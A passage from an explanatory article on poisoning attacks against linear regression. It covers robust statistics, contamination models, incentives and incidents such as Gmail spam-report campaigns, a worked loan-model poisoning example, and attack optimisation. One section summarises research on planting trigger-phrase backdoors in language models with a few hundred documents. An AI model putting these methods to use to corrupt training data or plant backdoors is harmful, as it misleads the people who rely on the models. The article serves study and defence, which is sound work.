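# Poisoned training data in regression, and the assumptions behind robust methods

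## Linear regression and the ways its data can be corrupted

Linear regression predicts one number from other numbers. For example, it can predict the cost of an insurance claim, the loss on a loan, or the right dose of a drug. The training data is a table of past cases. Each row records the values of the input variables, called features, and the quantity to be predicted, called the response. Fitting the model means choosing one weight per feature so that the weighted sums of the features come as close as possible to the recorded responses. These weights then give predictions for new cases.

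Anyone who can change the training data can change a regression model's predictions. Poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training rows to change the model. Robust regression, the branch of statistics that tries to keep a fit reliable when some rows are bad, predates concern about poisoning. It was developed to handle typing errors, faulty instruments and stray cases from other populations, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the good rows and how the bad ones arose.

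### The fit

With d features, the linear model is

$$y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b + \text{noise},$$

where the weights $w$ are the slopes and $b$ is the intercept. The residual of a row is its observed response minus the model's prediction, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest MSE on the training data. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, treat OLS as one member of a family that minimises

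$$\text{MSE} + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

OLS has no penalty term Ω. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which pushes some weights to exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training sample, so analysts judge a fit by its MSE on separate test rows. Jagielski and colleagues likewise measure an attack's damage by the rise in test MSE.

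The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the variance of a variable is its covariance with itself. With a single feature, the OLS slope is the covariance of the feature and the response divided by the variance of the feature. With several features, the matrix version of this formula multiplies the inverse of the features' covariance matrix by their covariances with the response. OLS is therefore computed from averages, and a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount.

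### One row against a hundred

Take 100 clean rows with a single feature of mean 0 and variance 1 and a true slope of 1, and fit a line through the origin. The OLS slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, here 100/100 = 1. Now add one row at x = 10, y = −10. The slope becomes

$$\frac{100-100}{100+100} = 0.$$

The one corrupted row out of 101 has reduced the fitted slope to zero, so the fit no longer shows the relation. Ridge and LASSO also give a slope of zero at every λ, because the numerator of the slope is zero.

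The added row has a large effect because of its leverage, which is how strongly its feature values let it pull the fit. For a line through the origin, a row's leverage is its $x^2$ divided by the sum of all the $x^2$. The added row has leverage 100/200 = 0.5, against 0.005 for a clean row at x = 1. The response is not part of this formula and determines only the direction of the pull. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) therefore separates good leverage points, which have unusual features but follow the majority's line, from bad ones, which do not follow it. A row with ordinary features and an unusual response is a vertical outlier.

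An ordinary mistake of the same size moves the slope far less. The added row lies 20 units below the true line. If a clerk misrecords the response of a clean row at x = 1 by 20 units, the slope moves by only 20/100 = 0.2. The gap widens with more data, because random mistakes go in both directions and largely cancel. If 100 typical rows among 10,000 clean ones have errors of 20 units with random signs, the slope typically shifts by about 0.02. Adding 100 rows at (10, −10) to the same 10,000 clean rows instead makes the slope zero again.

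A corrupted row may not have a large residual, because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Here the added row has pulled the line halfway, so its residual is 10 instead of 20. With ten copies of the row, the slope falls to −0.82 and each copy has a residual of about 1.8 in size, exactly that of a clean row on the true line at x = 1. Statisticians call this masking. Hubert and colleagues found it in a sky survey of 56,744 stars. Judging by the OLS residuals, most of the data seemed to follow one trend, but a robust fit revealed a large group of bad leverage points, which turned out to be giant stars.

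High-leverage points can distort a regression even when no attacker put them there. In *Least Trimmed Squares Regression with Missing Values and Cellwise Outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) modelled cancer death rates in 3,047 US counties from five features, including the county's median age. Some median ages were recorded as 400 years or more. OLS estimated the slope for age at −0.01, which made age look irrelevant. After the rows with impossible ages were removed by hand, the slope was −0.61.

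### What the corrupter knows and can change

Theorists classify bad data by who picks the bad values and what they know when picking them. The mildest case is random noise, where each response has a mean-zero error independent of the features. With n rows, d uncorrelated features of unit variance, and noise of standard deviation σ, the OLS estimate differs from the true weights by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, which approaches zero as n grows.

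Outliers that somebody chooses without seeing the data are harder to handle. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2022) studies such an oblivious adversary, who knows the true weights and the distributions of features and noise but none of the actual rows. He may add an error of any size to a fixed fraction of the responses. Any nonzero fraction is enough to push OLS arbitrarily far off, but other methods tolerate these errors well. Since the adversary cannot match his errors to the features, they fall on high and low values alike and act as noise with an odd distribution. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that the estimation error can still go to zero when outliers are the majority.

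Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, lets the corrupter design whole rows. Each row comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution Q of the corrupter's choice with probability ε:

$$(x,y) \sim (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

The adversary still does not see the sample, but he can now make the response depend on the features, so he can produce a row such as (10, −10).

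Strong contamination is at the top of the scale. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a definition in which the adversary inspects all n rows, removes up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary rows. Being able to remove rows makes the adversary stronger, because if only a few clean rows carry the information about some weight, he can delete exactly those. Poisoning research usually assumes a somewhat weaker attacker. In the white-box attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, but he only adds rows, and he keeps their values within the range of the clean data.

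Seeing the sample gives an adversary less extra power than this ordering suggests. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for a given type of corruption, an adversary who sees the sample and one who does not are equivalent up to a polynomial factor in the number of rows. The result covers added, removed and replaced rows. It does not make the oblivious adversary of Norman and colleagues equivalent to Huber's, because those two differ in what they may change.

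### Corrupt responses and corrupt features

Whether the corrupter can change the features makes a larger difference. Under Huber contamination, an error of about σε in the weights remains however much data the analyst collects. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved that if only the responses are corrupted, the error can go to zero at a constant ε as the sample grows, even if the corrupted responses depend on the features. This result corrected an earlier published bound.

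The idea behind the proof is simple with one feature. An error in the response of a row at x = 10 changes the slope implied by that row by only a tenth of the error. If the analyst can trust the features, he can keep only the rows where |x| exceeds some threshold t and fit those by median regression, which minimises absolute rather than squared residuals. The estimation error due to contamination then falls to about σε/t. For normally distributed features, t can only grow like the square root of log n, so this error shrinks very slowly as n grows. With many features, the method has to search over all directions, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve the same improvement.

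The result also requires every row to be equally likely to be corrupted. If the corrupter can target rows with large features while keeping the average corruption rate at ε, the leftover error of about σε returns. This is the realistic case for poisoning, since an attacker who can edit responses will edit the ones that affect the fit most.

Rows with large feature values are normally the most informative, but they become the most suspect when an attacker can change the features. Methods built for outlying responses then fail too. If the clean rows lie exactly on their line, median regression still returns a slope of 1 despite the row at (10, −10). But it weights each row by |x|, and the 100 clean rows have a combined weight of at most 100, so a single row at (200, −200) outweighs them all and changes the slope to −1. *Adaptive Capped Least Squares* (2021) makes the general point that one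 outlier in the features can have an arbitrarily large effect on such an estimate.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point measures this fragility as the smallest fraction of rows that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n numbers it is 1/n, and for the median it is about 50%. OLS and median regression both have a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible, according to *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022). Least trimmed squares, which fits only the h rows with the smallest squared residuals, can reach about 50%, though the usual choice of h, three quarters of the rows, gives 25%.

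A high breakdown point is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it only rules out an infinite error. Davies and Gather (2005) show this in *Breakdown and groups* with a deliberately trivial estimator, the OLS slope clipped to lie between −n and n. This estimator has the maximum breakdown point, 1, but on the 101 rows above it returns a slope of zero, just as OLS does.

To exclude such constructions, statisticians require equivariance, which means that adding $cx$ to every response must raise the estimated slope by $c$. No equivariant method can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose a corrupter adds $cx$ to the responses in half the rows of a clean table, producing table A. Subtracting $cx$ from every response in A restores those rows and changes the other half, producing table B. A and B each differ from the clean table in half of their rows, but equivariance forces their slopes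 to differ by $c$, so at least one of them is $c/2$ or more away from the clean slope. Because the corrupter can make $c$ as large as he likes, corrupting half of the rows can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

No method can reliably recover the true slope when the corrupted data could have come from more than one. Suppose a table holds 100 rows with slope 1 and 100 rows with slope −1, at the same feature values. An attacker could have produced this table by poisoning clean data of either slope, and nothing in the table shows which. Norman and colleagues construct a case in which even an oblivious adversary can create this ambiguity by corrupting half the data, because the feature has the same value in every row. The good results against oblivious adversaries therefore need features that vary.

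When bad rows outnumber good ones, an analyst can at best get a short list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) shows how to produce such a list from data that arrive in batches by source, with a length proportional to one over the clean share. To choose from the list, the analyst needs information from outside the poisoned table, such as a few rows that the analyst knows to be sound.

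A clean majority of rows does not guarantee exact recovery either. For some pairs of slopes, a corrupter can make data from the two models look the same by corrupting well under half of the rows. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) shows that data from a model with slope 0 and no contamination can look the same as data from a model with a nonzero slope and one third of its rows corrupted. It also gives an example with clean features and 40% of responses corrupted, where the false slope is 0.07. Guarantees for corruption below one half therefore only bound the error, and the size of the bound depends on the clean data, for instance on whether they are sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

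### Counting the poison

Papers count poisoned rows in two ways. The poisoning ratio γ is the number of poisoned rows divided by the number of clean rows. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) uses it under the name of corruption ratio, and Jagielski and colleagues use it under the letter α. The poisoned share ε is the number of poisoned rows divided by all rows, the quantity in Huber's model and in the breakdown point. Each follows from the other:

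$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

| Poisoned rows per 100 clean rows | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The difference between γ and ε is negligible when only a handful of rows are poisoned, but it can mislead readers at higher levels. For example, γ = 0.5 means that a third of the table is poisoned, and the barrier at one half is ε = 0.5 but γ = 1. Jagielski and colleagues remark that earlier work rarely considered a poisoned share above 20%, or 0.25 in their ratio, on the grounds that an attacker usually controls only a small part of the data.

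## Why poisoning is a separate threat where predictions are worth money

Theorists who study contamination give the corrupter no motive. They let him pick the worst rows he can and calculate how far the fit moves. In practice, somebody has to want a wrong prediction and needs a way of causing it. Poisoning is a different threat from dirty data where four premises hold:

1. Someone gains when the model errs.
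2. That person can put rows into the training data.
3. They know the learning method or can guess it.
4. They can coordinate their rows so that the errors all push the fit the same way.

If all four premises hold, the errors may not average out, because an attacker chose them to add up. More data then helps only to the extent that it reduces the attacker's share of the training data. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues) takes the motive for granted and calls machine learning a natural target because of its economic importance. The other premises need more evidence and hold only in some markets.

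### Who gains and who supplies the rows

When a prediction sets a price, the person on the other side of the contract makes money from an error in his favour. A borrower gains when a lender underestimates the loss on his loan. A seller gains when a valuation model overestimates the value of his house, and a buyer gains when the model underestimates it. Competitors can gain too, because if an insurer's model sets premiums too high for careful drivers, those drivers go to a rival. Drug dosing fits this pattern less well, since a wrong dose harms the patient. The plausible attackers are a manufacturer that would sell more if recommended doses were higher, or someone who wants to do harm.

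| Setting | Who supplies the rows | Who gains from an error | How an attacker's rows could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan pricing | Borrowers, through applications and repayments | Borrowers and brokers | Small loans that someone takes out only to repay them |
| House valuation | Buyers, sellers and agents, through recorded sales | Either side of a sale | Sales between related parties at a price of their choosing |
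| Insurance | Policyholders, through claims | Policyholders, repairers, rival insurers | Invented claims, or real ones that nobody files |
| Drug dosing | Hospitals and patients' devices | A manufacturer, or someone who wants to do harm | Hijacked devices that send false measurements |
| Fraud and malware detection | Customers and security firms | Fraudsters and malware writers | Bulk uploads to a shared platform |
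| Spam filtering | Mail users | Spammers | Fake accounts that mark spam as legitimate |

Adding rows to a company's training data is often easier than breaking into its computers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can inject data into a system that trains on user data just by opening an account. Firms collect reviews, feedback and insurance claims all the time, so an attacker needs a break-in only to change existing rows. Jagielski and colleagues describe two more routes. Security firms gather signs of new threats from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit entries. And if doctors adjust treatment using measurements from many patients' devices, someone who controls a few of those devices can affect the treatment of everyone else.

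The pipeline determines which parts of the training data a supplier can corrupt. Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky's research blog, describes a spam model that trains on message headers and uses the verdicts of Kaspersky's own filter as labels. A spammer writes his own headers but cannot set those labels directly. If users label the mail by pressing a "not spam" button, he can set both. Loan data are harder to corrupt than either kind of spam data, because a row is complete only after someone has repaid the loan or defaulted.

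Many companies give outsiders no direct access to their training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners who work with AI systems. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. The first figure overstates the protection, because some of the inaccessible datasets included data from public sources, which an attacker could corrupt before the company collected them. About 17% of the respondents with inaccessible datasets took more than half of their data from public sources, while 47% used none. The assumption that attackers can reach the training data therefore fails for a large share of companies, including many that train only on their own records, and it holds best where the public supplies the data.

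### Incidents on record

Researchers have poisoned regression models for loans, house prices and warfarin doses, but only in laboratory experiments where they controlled both the attack and the model. These experiments show what an attacker could do with a given set of rows, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a working system this way.

The best-documented field cases come from spam and malware. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how advanced spammer groups tried to shift Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report that any of them did lasting damage, so they show that attackers had the motive, access and coordination to attempt poisoning, but not that they succeeded.

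In the VirusTotal case, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to produce many variants of one file, and had uploaded them within a short time. Some variants received the ransomware label even though they did not run. The record does not identify the culprit or the motive.

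Practitioners report few other cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Two described poisoning, one of them only vaguely. The other said that employees of a partner firm who labelled training data had stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared they would lose their jobs to automation. These employees had direct access to the labels, so a defence aimed at outsiders would have missed them.

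None of these incidents is a confirmed attack on a regression model. The spam and malware systems sort items into classes, and the report on the labellers does not specify the type of model. The closest documented case is an attack on an average. Bursztein writes that in 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in the app stores. An average is a least-squares fit with an intercept and no features, so the arithmetic is the same, but no price or dose depended on the app's score.

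More recent work on regression argues mainly that attackers may be able to tamper with the training data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2026) points to engine monitoring, drug development and hedge funds, where training data may come from partly trusted suppliers or from devices that are easy to hijack.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Google and McAfee employ people to look for attackers, while a lender whose model has a slightly wrong slope has no sign that an attacker caused the error. The lack of incidents is also weak evidence that attacks are going unnoticed. Of the respondents who told Grosse and colleagues in 2022 that poisoning was irrelevant to them, eight doubted that anyone would bother to attack, and for many models they may well be right.

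### Guessing the method and coordinating the rows

A company that quotes prices from a linear model also reveals the model. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the intercept. If the quotes come straight from the model without rounding, d + 1 well-chosen applications are enough to solve for all of them. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about a third of respondents let outsiders both submit queries and see the outputs. Some allowed fewer than 100 queries, but 21 are enough to recover a linear model with 20 features.

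An attacker who cannot query the model can build his own. In the black-box attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training rows, so he collects a substitute dataset, fits the same kind of model to it and uses that model to design his poisoned rows. Sometimes he needs to know even less. If he wants cheaper loans for a certain kind of borrower, it may be enough to know that the lender charges them more because they default more often. Adding records of such borrowers repaying their loans will lower the price under almost any sensible method.

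One person with many accounts can carry out a coordinated attack alone. Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts and IP addresses, which grew partly because websites limit what each user can do. Acting in bulk leaves traces, however. All the VirusTotal variants had the same compile time, and their sudden arrival drew attention to them. Attackers with opposite interests, such as sellers who inflate recorded house prices and buyers who deflate them, may also cancel out part of each other's damage, but the two sides need not be equally strong.

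### Whether more data helps

A larger table protects the model if the number of clean rows grows while the number of attacker's rows stays fixed, but not if both grow at the same rate. A spammer who controls 1% of a mail provider's accounts may still control 1% after the provider doubles in size.

For overall accuracy, the share is what counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved that if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned share ε, the fitted weights move in proportion to ε and the loss on clean data generally rises in proportion to ε². Halving the share then removes three quarters of the damage. Dilution works less well with heavy-tailed data, which produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. Halder and colleagues solved a version of ridge regression that clips extreme values at the best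 level for the given poisoning. There the damage grows as

$$\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q} \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)},$$

where q measures how fast the tail of the squared feature values falls off. The first rate applies when rows far outnumber features, and the second when the number of features grows in step with the number of rows. At q = 3, halving the poisoned share removes 60% of the damage in one case and only 34% in the other.

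Experiments on language models seem to contradict the idea of dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough at any model size, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

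Regression shows why the two findings are compatible. Suppose a feature z equals 1 in the poisoned rows and 0 in every clean row. The clean rows then carry no information about its weight. OLS sets the weight to the average gap between the poisoned responses and what the rest of the model predicts for those rows, however many clean rows there are. Ridge regression shrinks the weight to

$$w_z = \frac{p}{p+\lambda N}\,\delta,$$

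where p is the number of poisoned rows, N the number of all rows and δ the average gap. If the analyst keeps the penalty strength λ fixed, more data does weaken the attack. If he lowers λ in proportion to 1/N as the table grows, only the number of poisoned rows matters. A trigger phrase that never occurs in clean text is in much the same position as z.

Most regression tables contain features that come close to this. For example, a valuation model might have a separate weight for houseboats and a table of 100,000 sales, of which 20 are houseboats. If an attacker adds 20 fake houseboat sales, they make up about 0.02% of the rows but half of the evidence on that weight, and they can move it halfway to any value he reports. Adding another 100,000 sales of ordinary houses would not reduce their effect. The attacker's influence depends on his share of the rows that affect the prediction he wants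 to change, which can be far larger than his share of the table.

Clean data can even make poison stronger. In the experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a language model trained only on poisoned lists of numbers never learned the intended habit of answering in German. Mixing in clean lists without the trigger made the backdoor appear, and adding more of them strengthened it. The paper explains this with a small regression model. If every row has the trigger, the penalty on large weights favours attributing the German to the task in general. Clean rows of the same task without German make the trigger the better explanation. The effect requires clean rows that closely resemble the poisoned ones, and for a table of fixed size it peaks at intermediate shares of poison, so it isn't a general reason to avoid collecting clean data.

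### What an attack might cost and earn

This example uses invented figures. A lender predicts the loss on a loan, as a percentage of the amount lent, and adds the prediction to the interest rate. The prediction uses one feature, x, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is 4% and the true slope is 2, so the predicted loss for an applicant at x = 3 is 10%. The training data has 10,000 clean rows.

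A broker specialises in applicants at x = 3. He arranges 100 small loans with that profile and makes sure that the borrowers repay in full. Measured from the averages, each loan adds a row at (3, −4). If the averages stay fixed, the slope becomes

$$\frac{20{,}000-1{,}200}{10{,}000+900} \approx 1.72.$$

The predicted loss at x = 3 falls by 0.83 percentage points, which saves $165 a year on a $20,000 loan. If each staged loan costs the broker $50 in interest and fees, the attack costs $5,000. He recovers this after 31 contracts if he can keep the saving. With 500 contracts, he gains about $82,600 in a year.

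As long as the staged rows are few, each one lowers the predicted loss at x = 3 by about 90/n percentage points, where n is the number of clean rows. On m contracts of $20,000 this is worth 18,000m/n dollars. A $50 row is therefore profitable when

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{50}{18{,}000} \approx 0.28\%.$$

A lender with a million rows is safe from a broker with 500 contracts, because the broker would need about 2,800 to profit from poisoning the data. But a lender with a hundred times the data probably also has far more customers, and a broker who keeps the same share of them still profits.

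Coordination also determines who has a financial reason to poison the data. A single borrower who stages one loan spends $50 to save $1.80, while the broker, who has 500 contracts, earns about $900 from the same row. Borrowers acting separately would therefore not poison this model, even if there were many of them.

The lender would struggle to notice. If losses on individual loans scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean squared error on clean test rows rises from 100 to about 100.08. The attacker's profit grows in proportion to the shift in the slope, but the added error grows with the square of the shift, so a small shift can be profitable and almost undetectable. The staged rows also look ordinary, because each lies one standard deviation from the true line, where an honest borrower at x = 3 who repays in full would be.

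In practice, the cost of poisoning a row varies widely. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images from the web, at roughly $60, or about 0.15 cents per poisoned image. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that sensors can be just as cheap to exploit. Few suppliers make them, so many share the same flaws, and an attacker who has hijacked one can hijack the rest at almost no further cost. A staged loan costs far more because it ties up money and needs a borrower who passes the lender's checks.

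Defenders can increase the number of contracts the broker needs without changing the regression. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user. If such limits raise the broker's cost per row from $50 to $200, he needs contracts equal to 1.1% of the clean rows instead of 0.28%. A 50% chance that the lender finds the scheme and discards the data also doubles the number of contracts he needs.

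### Cases that resemble poisoning

In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the input to a finished model to get the prediction he wants. Gmail has faced both evasion and poisoning. One spammer evaded the existing filter by hiding a list of reputable domains in an invisible part of his emails. The groups that reported spam as legitimate were trying to poison the data and so change the filter. Poisoning changes predictions for people who have never dealt with the attacker, whereas evasion normally affects only the items he alters.

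Label noise consists of unintentional errors in the recorded responses, like the clerk's mistakes described earlier. Distribution shift means that the world has changed since the data were collected, so accurate old rows give wrong predictions. Both are easy to confuse with an attack. One respondent in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described a case that looked like poisoning, in which a single family of malware became so common that it made the model worse. The cause was a badly configured filter.

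A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker teaches the model a response that appears only when an input contains his trigger. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* includes this later activation in its description of poisoning. Test error on ordinary rows does not reveal a backdoor, because those rows lack the trigger. The broker's attack has no trigger and shifts the price for every borrower with a similar profile.

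People who misreport only their own data for their own benefit are harder to classify. An applicant who overstates his income wants a better rate and does not care what happens to the weights, but his false row may still enter the next training table. If every applicant overstates income by 10%, the fitted slope on income shrinks by a factor of 1.1. Applicants who exaggerate then get the predictions that honest figures would have given them, and anyone who tells the truth pays too much. Even without coordination, the errors do not average out, because everyone has the same incentive. Strategic reporting can therefore bias a model as poisoning does, but the size of the bias depends on what helps each applicant rather than on what would move the fit furthest.

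Poisoned house sales can look the same in the data as honest ones. Suppose ten houses in one street sell for 40% more than the model predicts. The prices may be real and have risen because a railway station is about to open. The rows are then correct and unusually informative, and a filter that removes them makes the model worse for that street. Or a developer may have had his relatives buy the ten houses at inflated prices so that the model would value his remaining hundred houses more highly. The ten rows are identical in both cases, but only the developer has poisoned the table, because only he acted in order to change the model. The broker's case is harder still, since each of his staged loans was a real loan that the borrower repaid.

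These cases differ in intent, which should decide whether a company calls the police or updates its model. But no regression method can measure intent. It can only use the values in the table and what the analyst knows about where they came from, such as who owned the companies that bought the houses. A method that protects against the developer by discarding surprising sales will sometimes discard the honest ones.

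### The threat model and the all-knowing attacker

Security researchers describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the same categories and also sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur.

An availability attack aims to make predictions worse for everyone, while an integrity attack aims to change particular predictions and leave the rest alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also separate attackers who want any error from those who want a specific one, such as an overestimate. An attacker seeking money will usually want a specific error for specific contracts, as the broker does. Yet Jagielski and colleagues tested only availability attacks, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied attackers who accept any error. Their measure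 of damage, the mean squared error over all test rows, is better suited to general sabotage than to the broker's attack.

An attacker's knowledge can range from substitute data, in the black-box case, to the training rows, the algorithm and even the fitted weights. His capability covers how many rows he controls and what he can do to them. He may be able to change only the responses, only the features, or both. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates attackers who can shift existing rows within set limits from those who can replace them with arbitrary ones. A policyholder who pads a real claim is close to the first kind. A fraudster who invents claims is closer to the second, although he adds rows rather than replacing them.

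Liu and colleagues combine these elements in a game in which the defender moves first. He commits to a training method A. The attacker sees the method and the n clean rows D, and then adds a set P of at most γn rows, where γ is the poisoning ratio. The defender wants the method with the smallest worst-case prediction error:

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{|P|\,\le\,\gamma n}\ \text{Error}\big(A(D\cup P)\big).$$

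The order of moves favours the attacker, who chooses his rows after the defender has chosen a method and can look for whatever that method handles badly. If he had to choose first, the defender could pick a method against his particular rows. The game is also zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. A broker who wants cheap loans has a narrower aim than maximising the defender's loss, so the harm he does to overall accuracy cannot exceed the worst case.

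Critics object that no real attacker knows this much. Few brokers, for example, have seen a lender's loan book. Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2023 that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, and Liu and colleagues concede that the attacker they assume may be stronger than real ones. The standard reply is that a defence that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands every weaker one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* adds a rule from cryptography, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on its secrecy, since a determined attacker can often work out how it functions.

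Kerckhoffs's rule supports only part of the assumption. In cryptography the method is public but the key stays secret, whereas the attacker in Liu and colleagues' model also knows all the clean rows, so the defender has no secret left. The reasons for assuming that he knows the rows are the worst-case argument and the fact that similar data are often easy to get. The equivalence theorem described earlier also suggests that seeing the sample matters less than it seems to.

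Assuming a worst-case attacker is justified when evaluating a defence, but not when judging how dangerous an attack is in practice. If a method keeps its error small against an attacker who knows everything, a company can rely on that result against a broker who knows little. But an all-knowing attacker's success in the laboratory does not show that the broker could succeed too. Many published attacks need to be shown to work with such limited knowledge before they count as evidence of practical danger.

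Assuming too many poisoned rows does more harm than assuming the attacker knows too much. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey, 13 altered 10 to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Few of Grosse and colleagues' own respondents drew 10 to 30% of their data from public sources, and most who gave a figure drew none or less than 10%. A method that leaves out a quarter of the rows to survive such attacks does so even when the table is clean.

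Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that research on regression often considers too few poisoned rows, even though hijacked sensors can supply a large share of a table. Both criticisms can be right, since a bank that checks each borrower's identity faces a different attacker from a factory that buys all its sensors from one supplier. A defender who overestimates the amount of poisoning, γ, loses some accuracy, but one who underestimates it loses the guarantee, even against an attacker who knows nothing about the defense.

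## How a few chosen rows move a fitted model

An attacker who controls a fixed number of rows still has to decide what to put in them. The broker had little choice, because each of his rows had to be a real loan. Most researchers instead let the attacker set every feature and the response anywhere within an allowed range, then search by computer for the rows that do the most damage. Unless the attacker also tries to avoid detection, the search tends to end with rows far from the true line and at the edge of the range. Many defences work by looking for such rows.

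### Two nested problems

The attacker cannot set the weights himself. He picks rows, and the learner then picks the weights that best fit the whole table, including his rows. Jagielski and colleagues therefore write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{P}\ \text{MSE}(D',\hat w)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat w=\arg\min_{w}\,\big[\text{MSE}(D\cup P,\,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)\big].$$

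D holds the clean training rows, P holds the poisoned rows, and D′ holds the clean rows on which the attacker measures the damage. D′ can be D itself or a separate set. The attacker's task is a bilevel problem, in which the inner problem is ordinary training and the outer problem is the attacker's. It is the attacker's half of the game described earlier, with the defender's method already fixed.

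An attacker with a different goal only has to change the outer objective. The broker, for example, would minimise the predicted loss for applicants at x = 3. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the same derivation covers such targeted attacks.

Trying random rows is impractical for all but the smallest attacks. With 100 poisoned rows and 275 features, the attacker has 27,600 numbers to set. He needs to know how a small change to each number would affect the damage, which depends on how retraining would change the weights.

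### Replacing training with an equation

Training a linear model means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. At that point the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. Ridge regression has only one such point, and so does OLS unless some features are redundant. "The weights minimise the loss" and "the derivative of the loss is zero" are then the same statement. The second is an equation, which is much easier to work with than a search. Optimisation papers call it the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) condition. For an OLS line through the origin it is

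$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i-wx_i)=0,$$

where the sum runs over clean and poisoned rows alike. Each term is a row's feature value times its residual, and the terms have to cancel. If the attacker adds a row with a large feature value and a large residual, the slope must move until they cancel again.

Suppose he now changes one value in his row $(x_c, y_c)$ slightly. The equation must still hold after retraining, and this determines how far the slope moves:

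$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_c}=\frac{x_c}{S},\qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}=\frac{r_c-wx_c}{S}.$$

Here $r_c$ is the residual of the attacker's row and $S$ is the sum of $x^2$ over all rows. The attacker learns what retraining would do without retraining for every small change.

With several features, dividing by S becomes multiplying by the inverse of a matrix, which is essentially the covariance matrix of the features. The inverse is largest in the directions in which the features vary least, so an attacker can shift the weights most easily in those directions. In the valuation example, the houseboat weight is easy to shift because nearly every row has the same value for that feature. Ridge regression limits the shift by adding λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

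### Why the best rows lie at the edge

The first derivative above does not contain $y_c$. Each further unit of response moves the slope by the same amount, so the attacker has no reason to stop before the end of the allowed range. How much he gains per unit depends on the feature value. If $w_0$ is the slope without the attack, the total shift from one poisoned row is

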